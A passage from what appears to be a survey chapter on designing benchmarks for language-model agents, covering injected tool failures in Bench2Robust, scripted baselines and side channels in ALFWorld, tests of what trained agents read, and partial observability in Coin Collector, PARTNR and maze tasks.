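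If the agent has no other way to complete the task, the best response is to stop and say so, or to hand the task to a human. Most graders compare the final state with that of a completed task, so an agent that does this gets no credit, the same as one that keeps calling a broken tool until it runs out of steps.

The score is also hard to interpret when chance determines whether a fault persists. An agent that blindly repeats its calls looks robust whenever the fault clears, and even a sensible agent fails whenever it doesn't. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore decide before each episode whether and how the agent can still succeed.

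### Bench2Robust

Bench2Robust injects failures into existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues at Amazon applied it to τ²-Bench, to extended versions of its retail and airline tasks, and to the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, another tool-use benchmark. Each tool call has no injected failure with probability 0.60. Otherwise, the program draws one of nine failures.

| Failure | Probability | What the agent receives | Does the call take effect? |
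|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.06 | An error message after 30 seconds | No |
| Rate limit | 0.05 | "Too many requests" | No |
| Server error | 0.05 | "Internal server error" | No |
| Malformed response | 0.04 | Garbled output | No |
| Authorisation error | 0.03 | A refusal of access | No |
| Schema drift | 0.03 | A complaint about an unknown or missing field | No |
| Partial data | 0.05 | A normal reply with important fields empty | Yes |
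| Stale data | 0.04 | An old value, such as "pending" for a delivered order | Yes |
| Factual error | 0.05 | A value that is wrong by 10–25% | Yes |

Failures that block a call are slips. They are all visible to the agent and have a total probability of 0.26. Failures that let the call through are observation noise, because only the reply is wrong. They are silent and have a total probability of 0.14.

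After a visible failure, the agent can safely repeat the call because it has had no effect. With real services, however, a request to cancel an order may time out after the cancellation has gone through. Chen and colleagues do not simulate such cases.

At this rate, an episode with ten calls would be free of failures only 0.6% of the time. To prevent an unlucky streak from ruining a solvable task, the program injects at most five random failures per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. As a side effect of the second limit, an agent that repeats its call after every error message gets a reply without an error message in at most three attempts, unless the tool is blocked. A fixed retry routine is therefore enough for all visible random failures, and only silent errors and blocked tools require more judgement.

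Blocking works separately from the random failures and does not count towards the caps. Each episode belongs to one of three scenarios:

- The original path stays open, so the agent can succeed by retrying.
- The program blocks one of two equivalent tools for the whole episode, so the agent may have to switch to the other.
- The program blocks every path, so the agent should stop and pass the task on.

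The program chooses at random which of the two equivalent tools to block, so an agent that always uses the same one gets stuck about half the time. The retail tasks had few equivalent tools, so Chen and colleagues added five to the existing 16. One of the new tools finds a product by name when the lookup by product number is unavailable. The researchers used the unsolvable scenario only in training, because the existing graders give no credit for stopping, so their success rates do not measure whether an agent stops when a task is unsolvable.

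Across seven models and ten groups of tasks, the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations. The largest drop was 46.7 percentage points, from 71.9% to 25.2%, for the small model Qwen3-4B on one group of retail tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, the best of the seven on telecom tasks, fell from 91.2% to 71.1%. The only increase was 6 points on a group of 50 tasks, which is within the noise. All seven models have open weights and are weaker than today's best models, so the drops may differ in size for stronger models.

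Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a severe clean-call probability of 0.60, and they note that it does not estimate how often real services fail. They therefore varied this probability for Qwen3-4B on 402 tasks kept out of training. With no failures, the model solved about 64% of these tasks.

| Probability of a clean call | Success rate of Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 53.2% |
| 0.90 | 49.0% |
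| 0.80 | 35.3% |
| 0.60 | 21.6% |

Even a failure in one call out of twenty lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points. Changing the cap on failures per episode had a much smaller effect. The model solved 23.9% of the tasks with a cap of three and 21.9% with a cap of seven, which suggests that the first few failures cause most of the drop. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

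Much of the loss seems to come from how the agent responds to failures. Adding a note to the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's success rate under failures from 20.1% to 36.9% without further training. The note listed fallback tools, gave rules for retrying and included estimates of how often episodes had recovered from each kind of error. Combining the note with additional training brought the rate to 40.8%. The comparison somewhat favors the note, because the program updated the note's estimates after every test episode based on whether the agent had succeeded. A note with fixed estimates still raised the rate from 23.2% to 37.8% on a larger set of tasks, which included those used to make the estimates. Measuring how much of the remaining gap is avoidable would require a reference policy that makes the best use of retries and fallbacks.

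### Designed randomness and uncontrolled change

Li and colleagues class the slippery Frozen Lake as "nondeterministic", along with BrowseComp and WebVoyager, two benchmarks in which agents use the live web. In all three, the same action can lead to different results. For a benchmark designer, though, the randomness in Frozen Lake has little in common with the randomness of the live web.

Frozen Lake has a known distribution of outcomes because its designer specified it, so anyone can compute the best possible policy and its expected score, change the slip probability, and use a seed to repeat the same slips. By contrast, nobody knows the probability that an online shop will show a pop-up window or move its search box tomorrow, and nobody can restore yesterday's version of the site to test a second agent.

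Running more episodes of Frozen Lake brings an agent's average score closer to a fixed value. More runs may not help on a live website, where that value can change over time. If one agent scores 60% in March and another scores 50% in June, the second agent may be worse, or the site may have become harder to use. Running both agents in the same week makes the comparison fairer, but it does not make their scores comparable with that of a third agent tested the following year.

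Uncontrolled randomness can also disappear unnoticed. Machado and colleagues considered environments that keep running while the agent thinks, so that unpredictable communication delays change the outcome. These delays discourage memorised plans without extra work by the designer, but they vary between computers, and a fast enough connection makes the environment deterministic again.

Simulated customers fall between the two. Nobody has written down the probabilities of their replies, but a researcher can sample as many conversations as needed while the underlying model stays the same. If the provider changes or withdraws that model, the distribution of replies changes too, and old scores are no longer comparable with new ones.

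## Checking that a task cannot be solved without observing

A task can hide part of its state and still be solvable by an agent that observes or remembers almost nothing. One example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark that predates language-model agents. Each agent controls one soldier in the computer game StarCraft II and sees only the area around it. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only an identity number and the time step. These open-loop agents did worse overall than normal agents, but matched them on several maps and failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14. The teams and starting positions never changed, so a fixed sequence of moves often worked, as it did for the Brute on Atari.

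Agents may also not need memory, even when a task is partially observable. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from cooperative games. Memory significantly improved the score in only 16 of the 32 partially observable scenarios. The other five scenarios were fully observable.

Three things can let a language-model agent solve a benchmark task without the observations it was meant to require. One is a side channel, a part of the agent's input that reveals state the designer meant to hide. Another is a regular layout, which lets the agent find things by following a fixed search order. The third is pretraining, the model's initial training on a large amount of text, from which the agent may already know what it was meant to discover.

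### A search routine that solves ALFWorld

ALFWorld places household objects randomly but not evenly, so bowls, for example, are more common in some kinds of container than in others. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested whether a simple script could exploit this. Their script, Patrol, counts how often each kind of object appears in each kind of container in the training games, then searches the most likely containers first. It opens any that are closed and checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it follows a fixed list of steps for that type of task.

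If the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol might go to cabinets 6, 5 and 4, find the bowl in cabinet 4, then take it, clean it and put it away, for a total of ten steps. Patrol solved all 134 unseen games, which are set in rooms that don't appear in the training games, in an average of 9.7 steps. It also solved 138 of the 140 games set in familiar rooms. In one of its two failures, the ladle it needed was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in its search order.

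Chen and Chen describe ALFWorld as solvable open-loop. Patrol is technically a closed-loop policy because it stops searching when the target appears, but it reads only one yes-or-no fact per stop and never changes its search order based on what it observes. Its only belief state is its place in that order.

The expert program that comes with ALFWorld works similarly. According to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), it searches containers in the order of a table of usual locations, and it solved 122 of the 134 unseen games. In Chen and Chen's run, it solved 90.3%. The expert program can consult parts of the game's state that players cannot see, so Patrol did better with less information.

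A high score on ALFWorld still shows that a language model has learned the search order and the steps of each task, which Patrol's programmers had to write down. But the score is not evidence that an agent explores well or revises its beliefs, because an agent can solve the task without doing either.

### A list of allowed actions as a side channel

Patrol can get the one fact it uses without reading the observation. At every step, ALFWorld can supply a list of admissible actions, which are the commands the game would accept at that moment. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only if the observation also shows the bowl. A version of Patrol that read the list and ignored the observation also solved all 134 unseen games.

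The list does not reveal the bowl from across the room, so the agent still has to go to the cabinet. But the list duplicates the observation, and a success rate cannot show which of the two the agent used. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) had already noted this weakness in older text games in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, pointing out that if "unlock box" is a valid command, there must be a locked box.

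To separate the two sources, Chen and Chen made a decoy list that includes an option to take the target at every container, regardless of where the target is. With this list, the list-reading version of Patrol solved only 18.7% of the unseen games, while the version that reads observations still solved all of them.

Deleting the list changes more than the agent's view of the world, though it seems simpler. The task then mostly tests whether the agent can guess the game's vocabulary. Without the list, all six models in the study failed every game. One wrote "go to coffee table 1" when the game's name for the object was "coffeetable 1". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 11.48% of ALFWorld tasks per attempt with the list and 0.02% without it, even though the prompt still explained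 the format of commands. Without the list, 98% of its steps led to no action.

Text can also duplicate the information in an image. *GTR* (2025) trained an agent to play ALFWorld from pictures and removed the game's text description of each scene, because the agent could have read the text and ignored the picture.

### What trained agents read

Patrol shows what the benchmark requires. Chen and Chen developed LOOKOUT, a set of tests that change an agent's input or the environment, to find out what trained agents do. They ran it on the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on four agents that other researchers had trained from these models on ALFWorld by trial and error. The best of the four agents is GiGPO-7B, named after its training method.

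Four of the tests run complete games:

- In the blind test, every observation is empty but the action list is true.
- In the decoy test, the observation is true but the list offers the target everywhere.
- In the slip test, each valid manipulation of an object has a 30% chance of leaving the world unchanged.
- In the hint test, the task text names a container that holds the target (a true hint) or one that does not (a false hint).

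The table gives the percentage of the 134 unseen games that each agent solved. A dash marks a combination that Chen and Chen did not run.

| Agent | Normal | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy | Slips | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, reading observations | 100 | – | 100 | – | 33.6 | – | – |
| Patrol, reading the list | 100 | – | 18.7 | – | – | – | – |
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |
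| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |

GiGPO-7B solved three-quarters of the games without seeing any observations. Emptying the observations lowered its success rate by 17 percentage points and using the decoy list lowered it by 8, but doing both lowered it by 68. The observations and the list can largely substitute for each other, so a designer who tests them one at a time would underestimate how much the agent depends on them. With both changes, GiGPO-7B did about as well as the list-reading script does with a decoy list.

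The agents rely on different sources, though this is not visible in their normal scores. Without observations, GRPO-1.5B kept less than a third of its success, while GiGPO-1.5B, a model of the same size with different training, kept two thirds.

### Measuring the response to a single change

A complete game combines many decisions, so Chen and Chen also tested individual decisions. They took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved, then edited the input so that the correct next action changed. For example, they added the target to an empty cabinet, removed it from a full one, or showed a closed container as open and empty. They made each edit in the observation alone, in the action list alone, or in both.

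Their measure, called responsiveness, is

R = σ[π(A|x′) − π(A|x)].

Here x is the original input, x′ is the edited input, and A is the action the edit makes right or wrong. π(A|x) is the probability that the agent chooses A, which Chen and Chen estimated from eight samples. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. Suppose an agent never tries to take a bowl from an empty cabinet, but tries in six of eight samples after an edit puts a bowl there. Its responsiveness is 0.75. Responsiveness is 0 if the agent ignores the edit and 1 if it follows the edit completely.

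| Agent | Edit in observation | Edit in list | Edit in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

GiGPO-7B responded more to the observation and GiGPO-1.5B more to the list of commands. However, results from editing only one source can be ambiguous because the two sources may then contradict each other. If the observation shows a bowl but the list has no command to take it, an agent that does not reach for the bowl may have read the observation and trusted the list. Editing both sources avoids this ambiguity but cannot show which one the agent used.

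### Agents that do not check their actions

In its basic form, Patrol does not check whether its steps worked, a weakness that shows up in the slip test but not in its perfect score. Cleaning a bowl and putting it away takes three manipulations (take, clean, place). If each works with probability 0.7, all three work with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. Patrol solved 33.6% of the unseen games under slips. The close match is partly a coincidence, because some tasks need fewer manipulations and some need more. Tasks with two objects need four, which gives 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and Patrol solved 17.6% of those.

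After a slip, the game displays "Nothing happens". A version of Patrol that repeats its action after this message again solved every unseen game, taking 11.4 steps on average instead of 9.7. Chen and Chen call these failures silent, but an agent can detect them by reading the message.

GiGPO-7B rarely used this information. When it received "Nothing happens" in place of the true reply to a successful manipulation, its responsiveness was 0.03. After real slips, it repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. Its success rate still fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%, a difference that could be due to chance in 134 games. The agent went back to correct the failure later, when the next manipulation was not possible. This added an average of 7.4 steps per game, which usually fit within the 50-step limit. A designer who uses slips to test whether an agent checks its actions therefore has to count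 steps as well as successes, or lower the limit.

The false hint hurt performance more. GiGPO-7B went to the named container first in every unseen game, which is sensible if hints are usually true. A capable agent that finds nothing there should need only a few extra steps, but GiGPO-7B's success rate fell by 26.9 points. It apparently had trouble returning to its normal search after the hint failed.

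### How far these results reach

Chen and Chen tested only six open models, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and ran each one once per game. The decoy list and the slips also never occurred in the agents' training, so an agent that does read its input may still fail because the situation is new to it. To distinguish this from a failure to read the input, Chen and Chen suggest training a control agent on altered games. The results for Patrol do not depend on any model, so the conclusion about what ALFWorld requires is firmer than the conclusions about what agents do.

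In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, on a different part of the input, the task description. They replaced it with "xxxx" in the middle of ALFWorld games and allowed the agent to ask what it should do. The model still took an action in 81.3% of its responses, and in 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a container it had just reached. This shows that a capable model can produce plausible actions when an essential part of its input is missing, so plausible actions alone are weak evidence of what it has read. It doesn't show that the model ignores observations, because the model was using the observation and the history here.

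### Knowledge that the model brings with it

A language model may already know a game before playing it. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text games, includes a record of Claude 3.7 Sonnet thinking about a "grue" though the game had not mentioned one. Grues are monsters from *Zork*, a text adventure, so the model had evidently recognised the game. It could have known where things were without looking for them.

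Ordinary words can have a similar effect. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had models choose repeatedly among three actions with different average rewards. The models could learn these averages only by trying the actions. In the comparison below, only the names of the actions differ. The score, normalised regret, is 0 for an agent that always picks the best action and 1 for one that always picks the worst. UCB1, a standard exploration algorithm that ignores names, scored 0.15.

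| Names of the actions | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| "Highest" is the best action | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" is the worst action | 0.79 | 0.27 |

With helpful names, Qwen3-32B picked the best action almost every time, so it hardly explored. A benchmark with such names would have given it a perfect score for exploration. When the names were random strings, both models did about as well as the algorithm, but a third model, OLMo-3.1-32B, had twice the algorithm's regret. Removing the meaning of the names therefore does not by itself make a model explore well.

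### Memory improvability

Patrol and LOOKOUT assess how well an agent can do when it lacks information. A designer can also give an agent more information than the task normally allows. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call an environment memory improvable if agents with more information about the state perform better than agents with less, when all other factors are roughly equal. If the difference is close to zero, either the hidden state does not matter or something else is limiting the agents' performance.

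A one-player version of *Battleship*, in which the agent fires at squares of a grid to sink hidden ships, illustrates this. One agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second also sees a map of all its earlier hits and misses, and a third sees the ships themselves. With a good memory, the first agent could do as well as the second, but usually not as well as the third, because a record of past shots doesn't fully reveal where the remaining ships are.

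The house with the key in one of two rooms has the same three levels. An agent that gets no information earns 0 on average, the best agent that can look through the glass earns 5.9, and an agent that knows the room earns 10. Good use of observations can therefore raise the average only from 0 to 5.9. The remaining 4.1 is lost because looking reduces the reward and the noisy view sometimes misleads the agent. A designer who compares an agent only with the fully informed one would blame it for these unavoidable losses.

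Tao and colleagues found several other factors that can create or hide a gap. In some simulated robots, agents with memory that saw only part of the state did better than agents without memory that saw all of it. The type of neural network apparently mattered more than the missing information. Larger networks and training on more copies of the environment at once also raised scores, and badly chosen training settings could make memory look useless. Tao and colleagues therefore keep the general settings the same for all agents in an environment.

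Even this version of *Battleship* has a partial side channel. The program tracks earlier shots and blocks illegal moves, including firing at the same square twice, so an agent with no memory never repeats a shot. The agent still has to remember which shots hit.

When agents with memory do no better than agents without it, the result can also be due more to the agents than to the task. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to draw conclusions from other players' hints. Tessera and colleagues nevertheless found no significant benefit from memory, because the agents they trained had not learned to use it well. A stronger agent might benefit from memory in the same game.

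With language models, the better-informed agent can be the same model given the hidden facts in a short note, such as LOOKOUT's true hint. With this hint, GiGPO-7B failed one of the 134 unseen games instead of 11, so not knowing where the target was probably explains nearly all of its failures on the normal task. The hint raised GiGPO-7B's success rate by 7.5 points and GRPO-1.5B's by 17. Because the size of the gain depends on the agent, testing one model is not enough to measure it.

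### Making observation necessary

Chen and Chen recommend publishing the score of a scripted reference policy next to every model's success rate. If Patrol scores 100%, readers can see that a model's 92% doesn't show that it observed carefully. A low score from a script is weaker evidence about the task, because a better script might still solve it without observing. Patrol would probably do worse in a benchmark with a less regular layout.

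Designers can make layouts less regular by moving objects to unusual places. Suppose a key is in one of ten drawers and the agent may open three. If the key is in one of three particular drawers 90% of the time, an agent that always opens those three finds it 90% of the time. If all ten drawers are equally likely, the same agent finds it 30% of the time. Irregular placement still requires a limit that stops the agent from opening every drawer. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, moved objects in ALFWorld, changed the conditions for some actions and added distracting objects. The success rate of an agent trained only to complete tasks fell substantially, while that of an agent also trained to explore fell less.

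Replacing meaningful names with symbols removes the kind of clues that Austin and colleagues found, and symbolic task graphs take this idea further. But *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models played familiar games such as tic-tac-toe about as well when the rules were reworded to disguise them, and that they often recognised the original game from its rules. Symbols also don't stop an agent from learning a game by practising on it. When Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht replaced all text in 12 adventure games with meaningless codes, the final score of a small network trained on each game fell in only one of them. The network could learn which code to give in response to which. Designers therefore have to change the structure of the task as well as its names.

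The agent's input should also contain each hidden fact only once. In ALFWorld, listing every possible "take" command at every container would still teach the agent the game's vocabulary without revealing where anything is. State is not hidden if it is stored where the agent can read it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found that agents came across planted solutions in 79–81% of runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

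Finally, the instruction should not already contain the answer. In *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models succeeded on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, but on only 29–53% when the action's feasibility depended on facts about the environment that the instruction left out. The second group also requires more reasoning, so missing information may not account for the whole difference.

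### A short audit

A designer can check a new task in five steps, most of which need no language model or only a few runs of one.

1. Make two copies of an episode that differ only in the hidden fact, take the same actions in both and compare everything the agent receives. Until the agent does something that should reveal the fact, the two inputs should be identical. After that, the fact should appear in only one place.
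2. Run a fixed sequence of actions, then a script that searches the most common places first and reads one fact per stop. If either does about as well as the best model, the success rate cannot show that the model explores or tracks beliefs.
3. Empty or falsify each part of a model's input, first separately and then together. If the task includes slips, compare a script that checks its actions with one that does not, and count steps as well as successes.
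4. Give objects and actions meaningless names and move things to unusual places. A large drop in the score suggests that the model had relied on familiar words or layouts.
5. Give the same model the hidden facts in a short note, with the same step limit and settings. If the score does not rise, try a stronger model before concluding that the hidden state does not matter.

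## How agents behave when the same task is partly hidden

Giving an agent the hidden facts in a note shows whether they affect its score. Researchers can also run a whole set of tasks in two versions, one with the state visible and one with part of it hidden, keeping the goal, the actions and the model the same. The difference in scores measures the effect of hiding state. Without the visible version, a low score may mean that the task is hard for some other reason.

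### Finding a coin in nine rooms

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a text game called Coin Collector, in which an agent walks through nine rooms to pick up a coin. They wrote 100 problems and described each in two ways. The visible description lists every connection between rooms, while the hidden one lists none. In both versions, the agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, so in the hidden version it lacks only the route.

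An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route to the coin, and replans only when the game rejects a move. A conservative agent relies only on connections it has seen, so it walks to a neighbouring room, looks at the exits and plans the next stretch. In some tests, the aggressive agent also received ten true statistics about the rooms, which Huang and colleagues call priors. One was that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the problems.

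Each cell in the table gives the share of problems solved, the average number of failed attempts (rounds of planning that ended in a rejected move) and the average number of calls to the model.

| Version and agent | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, aggressive | 100%, 0.00, 1.00 | 100%, 0.00, 1.00 | 100%, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Visible, conservative | 98%, 0.02, 1.00 | 100%, 0.00, 1.00 | 98%, 0.02, 1.00 |
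| Hidden, aggressive | 99%, 3.10, 4.09 | 99%, 2.69, 3.68 | 100%, 2.61, 3.61 |
| Hidden, aggressive with priors | 100%, 1.47, 2.47 | 100%, 1.51, 2.51 | 100%, 1.62, 2.62 |
| Hidden, conservative | 100%, 0.03, 4.23 | 100%, 0.09, 4.43 | 100%, 0.00, 4.45 |

Hiding the connections barely changed the share of solved problems, but the agents needed about four calls instead of one. The aggressive agents also made about three failed attempts per problem, while the conservative agents made almost none. Calls and failed attempts both increased with the distance to the coin. Averaged over the three models, the conservative agent made 3.1 calls when the coin was two rooms away and 6.6 when it was five or six rooms away. The aggressive agent's failed attempts rose from 1.9 to 4.2 over the same range.

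The shares of problems solved are not strictly comparable between versions, because an agent gets one attempt at a visible problem and between 9 and 12 at a hidden one. In a second set-up, the model describes the map in a formal planning language, PDDL, and a conventional program computes the route. With DeepSeek-Flash, the conservative agent in this set-up solved 69% of the visible problems and 99% of the hidden ones. This gap came from the extra attempts, not from hidden maps being easier. The model often failed to update the agent's position in its description, and one such mistake ended a visible problem, whereas the agent could recover from it in a hidden one.

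A perfect score on the hidden problems also requires little skill. A script that always walks to the nearest unvisited room solved all 100. It averaged 7.15 actions, compared with 4.09 for a script that had the whole map.

### What guessing saves

With the priors, the aggressive agents in the table needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents, which never received the priors. Averaged over the three models, the conservative agents made 4.37 calls, while the aggressive agents made 3.79 without the priors and 2.53 with them. Guessing alone accounts for about a third of the saving, and the priors account for the rest. A conservative agent might also save calls by using the priors to decide which room to look at first, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

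Whether making fewer calls is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed move does. In Coin Collector, a rejected move leaves the agent where it was. With DeepSeek-Flash and the priors, the aggressive agent made 1.76 fewer calls per problem than the conservative one but 1.44 more failed attempts, so it does better only if a failed attempt counts as less than about 1.2 calls. Without the priors, it made 0.14 fewer calls and 3.07 more failed attempts, so it does worse even if a failed attempt counts as only a twentieth of a call. An agent that started aggressive and turned conservative after several failures fell in between when it had the priors, with 1.01 failed attempts and 2.71 calls.

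Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat the priors almost as facts. They found that aggressive agents, when writing maps in PDDL, relied much more on connections with high percentages than on those with low ones. This may be reasonable, because the form of PDDL used in the study cannot express that a connection is 86% likely, and an agent that must write a single map does well to choose the most likely one.

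The visible version provides better evidence because its description already contains every connection, so the priors add nothing useful. Without priors, none of the three models' aggressive PDDL agents failed by contradicting the description, but with priors, DeepSeek-Flash's agent did so in 5 of the 100 problems, Gemini-3-Flash's in 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's in 1. In some hidden problems, Gemini-3-Flash also put a connection with a high prior probability back on its map after observing that it did not exist. That observation should have lowered the probability to zero, whatever the prior.

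The priors in this experiment were always accurate, because Huang and colleagues computed them from the same 100 problems. The experiment therefore does not show how much harm a misleading prior would do.

Another experiment compared the same strategies in a simplified version of ALFWorld with five rooms, where the models had to rely on common sense about where household objects belong. Among agents that planned directly, the aggressive ones made 33% fewer calls than the conservative ones with DeepSeek-Flash and 38% fewer with Qwen3.8-27B, and all of them solved at least 98% of the tasks. The PDDL agents solved between 26% and 75%. The experiment had no version with all objects visible, so it cannot show whether the PDDL agents' low scores came from the hidden objects or from the difficulty of describing a household in PDDL.

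### The same success rate in half the time

A longer task shows more clearly how a success rate can miss the effect of hiding state. In the PARTNR benchmark, a robot and a simulated human do household jobs together, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 PARTNR tasks with a language model controlling each agent. Both agents know the rooms and furniture from the start. In the hidden version, they have to find the objects, and each sees only what is in its own field of view. In the visible version, both always know where every object is. A third version is like the hidden one, except that the agents pool their knowledge of objects whenever they are in the same room.

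| Model | What the agents know about objects | Success rate | Simulator steps | Unnecessary rearrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | What each has seen | 76.0% | 3,056 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | The same, pooled when they meet | 76.9% | 3,041 | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Everything | 76.9% | 1,742 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | What each has seen | 60.9% | 4,214 | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same, pooled when they meet | 54.3% | 4,914 | 69.6% |
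| Llama-3.1-8B | Everything | 64.7% | 2,383 | 60.0% |

For the larger model, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 76.9% both when the agents pooled their knowledge and when they knew everything. But full visibility shortened the average episode by 43%, from 3,041 steps to 1,742. Without pooling, the success rate was 0.9 points lower, well within the error of two single runs. A reader who saw only the success rates might conclude that hiding the objects had no effect on this model.

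Much of the extra time went into searching. With the larger model and no pooling, the robot first picked up an object after 909 steps and the human after 1,100, compared with 387 and 428 in the visible version. The extra searching rarely caused a task to fail, probably because each agent could use up to 20,000 steps, several times the average length of an episode. With a tighter limit, it would have caused some tasks to fail.

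Hiding information can also lower the success rate directly, as it did in Shi and colleagues' simulated bank. An agent that misses a document may apply a wrong rule without detecting the error, whereas failing to find a plate shows the agent that it has to keep looking.

Even when nothing about the objects was hidden, 35.6% of the larger model's actions were unnecessary rearrangements, only slightly less than the 39.4% in the hidden version. Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute most of this waste to poor coordination, with both agents choosing the same object. A designer who saw only the hidden version might have blamed these rearrangements on missing information.

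More information can make a weak agent perform worse. When the agents pooled their knowledge, the smaller model's success rate fell by 6.6 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, and its episodes grew longer. The pooled record shows where an object is but not who moved it. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the smaller model duplicated work because it could not tell which objects its partner was already handling. When each agent could also see its partner's actions while they were in the same room, the success rate recovered to 62.3%.

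Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, made better use of pooling. Their success rates hardly changed, at about 80% and 82%, but their episodes became 25% and 23% shorter. Szlatincsán and colleagues did not run these two models in the visible version, so it is unknown how much the remaining hidden information slowed them.

### What a partner will do next

Even the visible version of PARTNR hides the partner's intentions. In some runs, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. With full knowledge of the objects, the larger Llama model predicted the right type of action, such as "pick" or "navigate", less than half the time.

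Making these predictions lowered the success rate in 19 of 20 comparisons. The loss was usually smaller when agents knew more. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 7.1 points when each agent relied on its own view of the objects, and 2.4 when the agents pooled their knowledge and could see each other's current actions. The larger Llama model lost between 3.1 and 4.8 points in the hidden versions and at most 1.6 in the visible one. The smaller Llama model, however, lost about 6 points in both versions when it could not see its partner's actions.

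Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents acted on their predictions, for example by leaving a job undone because they expected the partner to do it. This would resemble the aggressive strategy in Coin Collector, except that a wrong guess about a partner produces no error message, whereas a wrong guess about a corridor leads to a rejected move that lets the agent correct its map at once. The explanation remains uncertain because asking for a prediction also made the prompt longer, which may have lowered the scores by itself.

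### Wandering in the fog

Mazes make it easier to see how an agent goes wrong, because every wasted move shows on the map. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, planned to run the same mazes with and without fog. With fog, the agent could see up to three cells away, walls blocked its view, and every cell it had seen stayed on the map. It also received the full record of its moves.

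Their main model, GPT-OSS-20B, did so badly in the fog that they dropped this version. It backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends already on its map. Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step from its current position and hardly ever with its earlier moves, a pattern they call "tunnel vision". Telling the model to reason for longer did not help, nor did showing it its reasoning from previous steps. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, did not try to walk into walls, but it also backtracked needlessly and entered known dead ends.

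These observations suggest that forgetting does not fully explain the problem. The map showed the dead ends, so the model did not have to remember them, but it often failed to use the map to rule out routes. An agent that chooses afresh at every step can also lose time by switching between two equally good routes, although seeing its earlier moves could remind it which one it had begun.

Arghal and colleagues give no scores for the foggy version, so the size of the effect is unknown. Counting the wasted moves, as measures of exploration error do, would have shown how common they were. They did test GPT-OSS-20B in the visible version, where it chose a best move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. It was always right on grids without inner walls, but only 67% of the time in the most maze-like ones. Some of its mistakes in the fog would probably have occurred with a full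 view too. There are no such results for GPT-5.1-Thinking in the visible version, so its failures could come from the fog or from the mazes themselves.

Arghal and colleagues made the maze fully visible because they wanted to find out whether the model pursues a goal. In a partly hidden maze, an agent may take a bad route because it has a poor memory, a wrong belief about the map or a need to explore. A fully visible task gives a clearer result when the designer isn't testing memory, mapping or exploration.

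### Loops and favourite directions

Sandfuchs and colleagues tested nine models on their map with a 5 × 5 view, in three layouts called Easy, Medium and Hard. In one task, the agent had 400 steps to reach a goal whose position it knew. The table shows success rates for some of the agents after they saw five examples of moves, with the average number of steps in successful attempts in brackets. The shortest route takes 24 to 26 steps in every layout.

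| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (44) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (28) | 100% (46) | 100% (40) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (28) | 0% | 100% (50) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (91) | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) |

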